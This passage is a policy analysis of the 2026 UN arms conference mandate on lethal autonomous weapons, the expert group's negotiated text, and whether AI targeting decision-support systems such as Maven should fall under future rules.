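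The expert group will work on an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will wait until the draft is complete to decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

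Every decision under the convention requires consensus, so a few states can block what most want. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a protocol. Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms.

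Switzerland called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Both reactions are reasonable, since a mandate to write an instrument goes further than another round of discussion, but the governments that opposed a treaty in November can oppose one again in 2028.

The delegates will have a set of elements to work from, which the expert group adopted by consensus in September. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, the group's chair says that these include a characterisation of autonomous weapons, a requirement for human control and judgement, and measures to reduce risks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considers the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it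 doesn't reflect all the group's progress.

States made concessions on the text. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, the chair explains the removal of a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. Some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" might have weakened existing obligations. The chair also changed a passage that had called on states to ensure that people understand these weapons, so that it now requires only that the weapons can be understood.

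The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that the group reached "Consensus Without Agreement". Türkiye's statement in a United Nations transcript supports that reading. Türkiye was ready to join the consensus but said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards, that each state should conduct weapon reviews according to its own obligations, and that the text shouldn't serve as a step towards a binding instrument. A government can endorse the text on those terms without changing how it buys or uses weapons.

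### Whether the rules will cover decision support

The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems. On an ordinary reading, it doesn't cover Maven, because Maven recommends targets but people decide whether to attack them. It also wouldn't cover much of the software that brings open-source reports into targeting.

Closer links between software and weapons could make it less clear what counts as an autonomous weapon. Suppose a platform can detect a vehicle, send its coordinates to a launcher and order it to fire, but commanders have set it to wait for a person's approval. Because the expert group's characterisation depends on what a system can do, the platform and launcher together might count as an autonomous weapon even with the approval step switched on. States could dispute this reading, and the new mandate gives them a reason to settle it.

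Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for decision support: include it in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of these, so the choice will depend on what governments are willing to support.

Including decision support would use delegates' existing expertise on human control. It would also reduce the temptation to avoid the rules by adding a person who approves every target in seconds. But targeting software is already widespread, so governments that resist limits on autonomous weapons would probably resist limits on systems like Maven even more, and any of them could block the whole instrument.

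A separate process could focus on problems that the weapons talks were not designed to solve, such as old databases, copied reports and over-reliance on recommendations. But it would take time to set up, and small delegations might struggle to follow both sets of talks. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether one is needed, apply what they have learned about autonomous weapons, and commission research on the gaps.

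Existing law would still apply to decision support if states took no specific approach to it. The duty to verify a target applies whether the target first came from an analyst, a chatbot or a map label. But that duty doesn't specify how old a record may be, which sources staff must log, or how often an army must retest its software. Governments can set those requirements for their own forces without waiting for consensus in Geneva.
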